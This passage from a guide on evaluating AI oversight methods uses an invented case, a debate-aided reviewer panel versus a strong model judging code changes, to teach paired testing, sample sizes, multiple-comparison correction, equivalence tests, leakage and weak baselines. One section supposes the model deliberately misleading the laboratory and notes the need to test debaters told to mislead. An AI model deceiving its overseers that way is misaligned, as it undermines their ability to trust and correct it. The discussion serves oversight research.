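For the panel and the model, this gives nearly the same interval as the formula. Both calculations assume that the changes are independent. If the 400 changes came from 80 projects with five each, the laboratory should draw whole projects in step 2, because a method that does well on one change in a project will often do well on the rest.

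Ignoring such groups can lead to seriously underestimating how many questions a comparison needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined neighbouring models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. One pair differed by 6.6 points, and about 430 questions seemed enough to confirm the gap. But the difference was concentrated in a few subjects, and after allowing for that, Kotawala estimated that 13,621 questions were needed, more than the benchmark has.

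*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. It also describes a useful check, comparing a model with itself. If the laboratory runs the strong model twice with the same settings and the results differ by 3 points, a 2-point lead over either run is weak evidence of improvement. Neither this check nor the bootstrap accounts for the choice of reviewers, and five different reviewers reading the same debates might score several points higher or lower.

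### How many items the comparison needs

The number of items depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how often the two arms disagree. Kotawala gives the formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level. When the arms disagree on 16% of items and δ is 2 points:

variance of the paired difference: 0.16 − 0.02² = 0.1596  
items needed: (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1596 / 0.02² ≈ 3,130

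With 400 changes, the smallest difference the laboratory could detect this reliably is 5.6 points, which it could have worked out beforehand by counting disagreements on the tuning changes. Detecting a 2-point gain as reliably would take 3,130 changes. At $41 a change, running the panel on that many would cost about $128,000, and the laboratory might well decide that a 2-point gain isn't worth confirming.

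Pairing already greatly reduces the number of changes the test needs. If the panel and the model had judged different changes, each would have needed about 5,800. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) therefore recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors when models answer the same questions.

A small test also exaggerates the gains it does detect. With 400 changes, a lead has to reach about 4 points to be significant. If the panel's true lead is 2 points, any significant result in its favour will show about double that lead or more. Lin measured how unstable small tests can be by drawing 20,000 random sets of 200 questions from a benchmark of 900. The method led by 1.2 points on the full benchmark, but it trailed in 35.8% of the small sets.

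### What a 2-point average hides

The strong model made 76 errors, and the panel was right on 36 of them. For a laboratory that doesn't fully trust the model, this may matter more than the panel's 2-point lead, because the panel would have stopped nearly half of the model's wrong verdicts. That figure means little without the panel's record on the 324 cases the model got right, of which the panel got 28 wrong. A coin toss would be right on about as many of the model's errors (38), but it would get about 162 of the other 324 cases wrong.

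The two rates show what could happen if the model became less reliable. Suppose it misled the laboratory often enough to be right only 60% of the time, and the panel's rates stayed the same:

panel's accuracy: 0.6 × 296/324 + 0.4 × 36/76 = 0.55 + 0.19 = 74%

The panel would then lead by 14 points. If it caught deliberate errors only half as often as honest ones, it would lead by about 4 points. But the debaters are copies of that model, so the laboratory would still need to test the panel with debaters told to mislead.

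The average also depends on the mix of flawed and sound changes. Suppose the panel caught 170 of the 200 bugs and passed 162 of the 200 sound changes, while the model caught 154 and passed 170. The panel is 8 points better on flawed changes and 4 points worse on sound ones, which averages to its 2-point lead. If only 2% of changes in daily use contain a bug, the sum comes out differently:

0.02 × 8 − 0.98 × 4 = −3.8 points

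In daily use, the panel would catch more bugs than the model but would be less accurate overall. A report based on a test set in which half the items are flawed should therefore give the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

### Several baselines and many entrants

The laboratory has six baselines besides the floor. If the panel were exactly as good as all six and the tests were independent, there would be a 26% chance that at least one comparison came out significant. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by six, the next by five and so on, then raising any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match.

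| Baseline | Panel's lead | Panel alone right / baseline alone right | p | p after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reviewer | +15 | (bootstrap) | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Reviewer chosen beforehand | +9 | 78 / 42 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Majority of five | +8 | 66 / 34 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Weighted pool | +6 | 60 / 36 | 0.019 | 0.057 |
| Strong model alone | +2 | 36 / 28 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Nine samples with a vote | −1 | 30 / 34 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

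The 6-point lead over the weighted pool was significant before the correction but just missed the threshold after it. The correction has to cover every comparison the laboratory ran, including any it leaves out of the report. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to all pairs by default.

A single comparison named in advance doesn't need a correction for multiple comparisons. Neither does a claim that the panel beats every baseline, because the panel has to pass all six tests, so one lucky result isn't enough to support it. Here that claim fails because the panel doesn't pass the tests in the last two rows.

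With hundreds of entrants, researchers often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the correction that Dominus applied to 527 ForecastBench entrants. The winner's score also needs correcting, because coming top of a long list is partly luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks with 173 entrants. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the tasks, ranked all the entrants on each subset, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. Rescaled to 500 tasks, the excess was 0.9 points, which lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%.

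The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. A new entry that beats the record by half a point may therefore be no better than the previous record holder.

### "Not significantly different" does not mean equal

The panel and the strong model don't differ significantly, but that isn't enough for the laboratory to report that they are equally accurate. The interval also includes a 5-point lead, and a test with only 20 changes would have found no significant difference between almost any two methods.

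Showing that two methods are equal for practical purposes requires a margin and a different test. The standard one, called TOST (two one-sided tests), asks whether the data rule out a difference as large as the margin in either direction. In practice, the 90% interval must lie entirely inside the margin:

90% interval: 2 ± 1.645 × 2.0, or −1.3 to +5.3 points  
margin: −3 to +3 points

The interval extends beyond +3, so the test doesn't establish equivalence, and the result is inconclusive on both questions. The lower end of the interval is −1.3, so the result does support the weaker claim that the panel is not more than 3 points worse than the model. The laboratory could have planned to test that claim.

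Equivalence can take more items than people expect. Singh's planning formula uses 1.64 + 0.84 as its multiplier and describes this as 80% power when the true difference is zero. That gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing, but both must pass, and the chance of that is only 60%. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives the intended 80%:

(1.64 + 1.28)² × 0.16 / 0.03² ≈ 1,520 changes

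A laboratory has to choose its equivalence margin before it sees the interval. If it looked at the interval and then announced equivalence within 6 points, it would have fitted the margin to the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls a figure chosen after seeing the interval an exclusion bound, meaning that the data rule out larger effects. Elasky and colleagues word their null results this way. For the two pairs of models that gained nothing from debate, they report no lift larger than about 3 to 5 points and add that the results are not formally equivalent to zero.

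Claims of equality rarely meet this standard. Singh checked 16 claims that a compressed model (one stored in less memory) performs as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance, and none released item-by-item results for the tasks behind the claim. In 145 of the comparisons Singh collected from public records, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't make two overseers interchangeable, so a report should give the number of items each overseer alone got right, along with the net difference.

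### Reporting what each arm cost

Reviewing the 400 changes cost $16,400 with the panel and $40 with the strong model. The panel got eight more verdicts right than the strong model, at an extra cost of about $2,000 per additional correct verdict. The nine-sample vote cost $360 and got four more right than the panel.

The 8-point lead over the majority of five doesn't show whether debate is worth its price either, because the aided reviewers cost $41 a change and the five unaided ones cost $25. The laboratory didn't run the fair test of that claim, which is a vote of eight unaided reviewers at $40 a change, with a rule for ties.

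The comparison should also include the time spent on one-off steps. In Lin's table, the version with transcripts takes 12.8 seconds per question and evenly spaced frames take 10.0. The table leaves out the time to make the transcripts, about 31 seconds per question. That is reasonable if later questions reuse the same transcripts, and Lin states the omission openly, but a reader who compared only the table's figures would think the two methods take nearly the same time.

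### Leaked answers

A test is no longer fair if one arm has had access to some of the answers. Suppose 40 of the 400 changes came from public projects, and the strong model's training data included later discussions of their bugs. If the model got all 40 right instead of its usual 32 or so, it would have 8 more correct verdicts, which is the whole gap between the model and the panel. The debaters might benefit from the same leak, so the laboratory can't tell which way the leak distorts the comparison.

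A common check for leaks is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on forecasting questions that resolved after the training data ended, so the models could not have memorised any outcome. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, a pattern that an auditor would read as a leak. Models know more about the period just before their training data ends, and this knowledge goes out of date.

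Even a partial leak can inflate a forecasting score badly. Suppose that, without the leak, a model would give a 60% probability to an event that happens, for a squared error of 0.16. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, cuts the error by three-quarters, to 0.04.

Zhang and Stadie recommend measuring leaks against a clean reference. One option is a second model whose training ended before any of the test events. If the suspect model's advantage on older questions is larger than the clean model's, the excess estimates the leak, provided both models' knowledge ages in the same way.

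Models that search the web can also find answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that search agents could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical benchmark. Assuming that questions with and without leaks are equally hard, they estimate that these leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on the benchmarks they studied. They recommend private test sets, searches that cannot reach the benchmark, and open logs of every page the agent visited.

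The choice of questions can leak information too. Paleka and colleagues note that people who write forecasting questions after the events tend to draw them from later news, so they write fewer questions about the following year for a company that shut down. A forecaster can then do well by guessing that any company in the test survived. The remedy is to use only questions that someone could have resolved whichever way events had gone.

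### Baselines that go stale

Suppose a new version of the strong model comes out two months after the test and scores 86% alone. The laboratory can no longer claim that the panel, at 83%, is the best available. But the panel's debaters were copies of the old model, so comparing the panel with the new model would be unfair. The laboratory has to rerun both arms with the new model, and it can't assume that the gap will stay the same. When Elasky and colleagues gave the same debates to a stronger judge, debate's lead shrank because the baseline improved.

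Cost makes this problem worse. Rerunning the two model arms takes $400, while rerunning the panel takes over $16,000, so researchers are likely to rerun only the model arms and keep the old human scores. Good Judgment has made this complaint about the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts on ForecastBench. A date beside every score would let readers see the mismatch.

AI systems may also make good baselines easier to build. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from studies that introduced new deep-learning methods in leading scientific journals. They asked Claude Opus 5 to write a reasonable baseline for each, using ordinary processors and no pretrained models. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the published method.

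Ellington and colleagues measure a baseline's strength as the share it recovers of the method's gain over a trivial rule. In the invented case, where the trivial rule is to approve everything, the majority of five recovers (75 − 50) / (83 − 50), or 76%, of the panel's gain. The nine-sample vote recovers 103%. The median in their study was 95.5%. That figure may not hold for science in general, because the model could usually read the published score it had to reach and the study covers only papers with public data.

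### The sentence each comparison permits

| Baseline | What the laboratory may write |
|---|---|
| Approve everything | "The panel's verdicts are far better than approving every change." |
| Average reviewer | "Five reviewers with debates are more accurate together than one typical reviewer alone." The 15 points include the effect of pooling. |
| Reviewer chosen beforehand | "The panel beat the reviewer we would have picked by 9 points (±5)." |
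| Majority of five | "A panel that read debates beat an unaided panel of the same size by 8 points (±5), at a higher cost." |
| Weighted pool | "The panel scored 6 points higher than our best unaided pool, but the lead was not significant after correction." |
| Strong model alone | "We could not tell which is more accurate. The difference lies between about −2 and +6 points. The panel corrected 36 of the model's 76 errors and spoiled 28 of its 324 right verdicts." |
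| Nine samples with a vote | "The panel scored 1 point lower (±4) than a vote that cost about one forty-fifth as much." |

The evidence doesn't support the laboratory's original claim, but it does support a narrower one about helping a panel of reviewers. The narrower claim could still matter if the law requires people to make the decision.

A short table is enough for readers to check all this. It adds to the five items Singh asks for: a margin, a paired test, the disagreements, the sample size needed and the item-by-item results.

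| Report | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Claim and main baseline | Panel more accurate than the strong model alone, written before scoring |
| Test items | 400 private code changes, 50% flawed, none used for tuning |
| Tuning | 150 other changes, ten prompts for each arm |
| Scores | Panel 83%, model 81%, floor 50% |
| Disagreements | 36 in the panel's favour, 28 in the model's |
| Difference | +2 points, 95% interval −2 to +6 |
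| Items needed | 400 used, about 3,130 needed to detect 2 points |
| Other comparisons | Six in all, Holm correction |
| Equivalence | Margin ±3 points, not shown |
| Cost per change | Panel $41, model $0.10 |
| Versions and dates | Model version and test date for every arm |
| Data | Every verdict from every arm, released |

### Signs that a published baseline is weak

Weak baselines are common enough to be worth checking for. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a team that tried to replicate seven papers on improving models' reasoning by reinforcement learning traced the reported gains to understated starting scores. The same paper describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), which found that 60 of 76 papers claiming to solve certain physics equations faster with machine learning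 understated the performance of the standard methods. The review also found signs that negative results often go unpublished.

These signs should make a reader suspicious:

- The baseline's score is lower than one already published for the same method on the same test. Ritzert found this for up to 29.6% of the individual results on one dataset.
- The method pools many answers, and the baseline is one answer or the average member.
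- The report states how the researchers tuned the method but not how they tuned the baseline.
- The baseline has an obvious handicap that is easy to remove. In one of Lin's tests, a method limited to a single frame led by 10 points on 200 questions against a baseline that always used the video's first frame. On all 900 questions, a baseline that used the middle frame scored 2.4 points higher than the method.
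- The baseline uses an older model, less information or a smaller budget than the method.
- The abstract gives the lead over a weak baseline, and a stronger one appears only in the body or an appendix.
- The report gives no floor, so readers can't tell whether the baseline beats approving everything.
- The gain is a few points on a few hundred items, with no interval and no count of disagreements.
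- The researchers had the data for a stronger baseline, such as a vote over answers they had already collected, and didn't report it.
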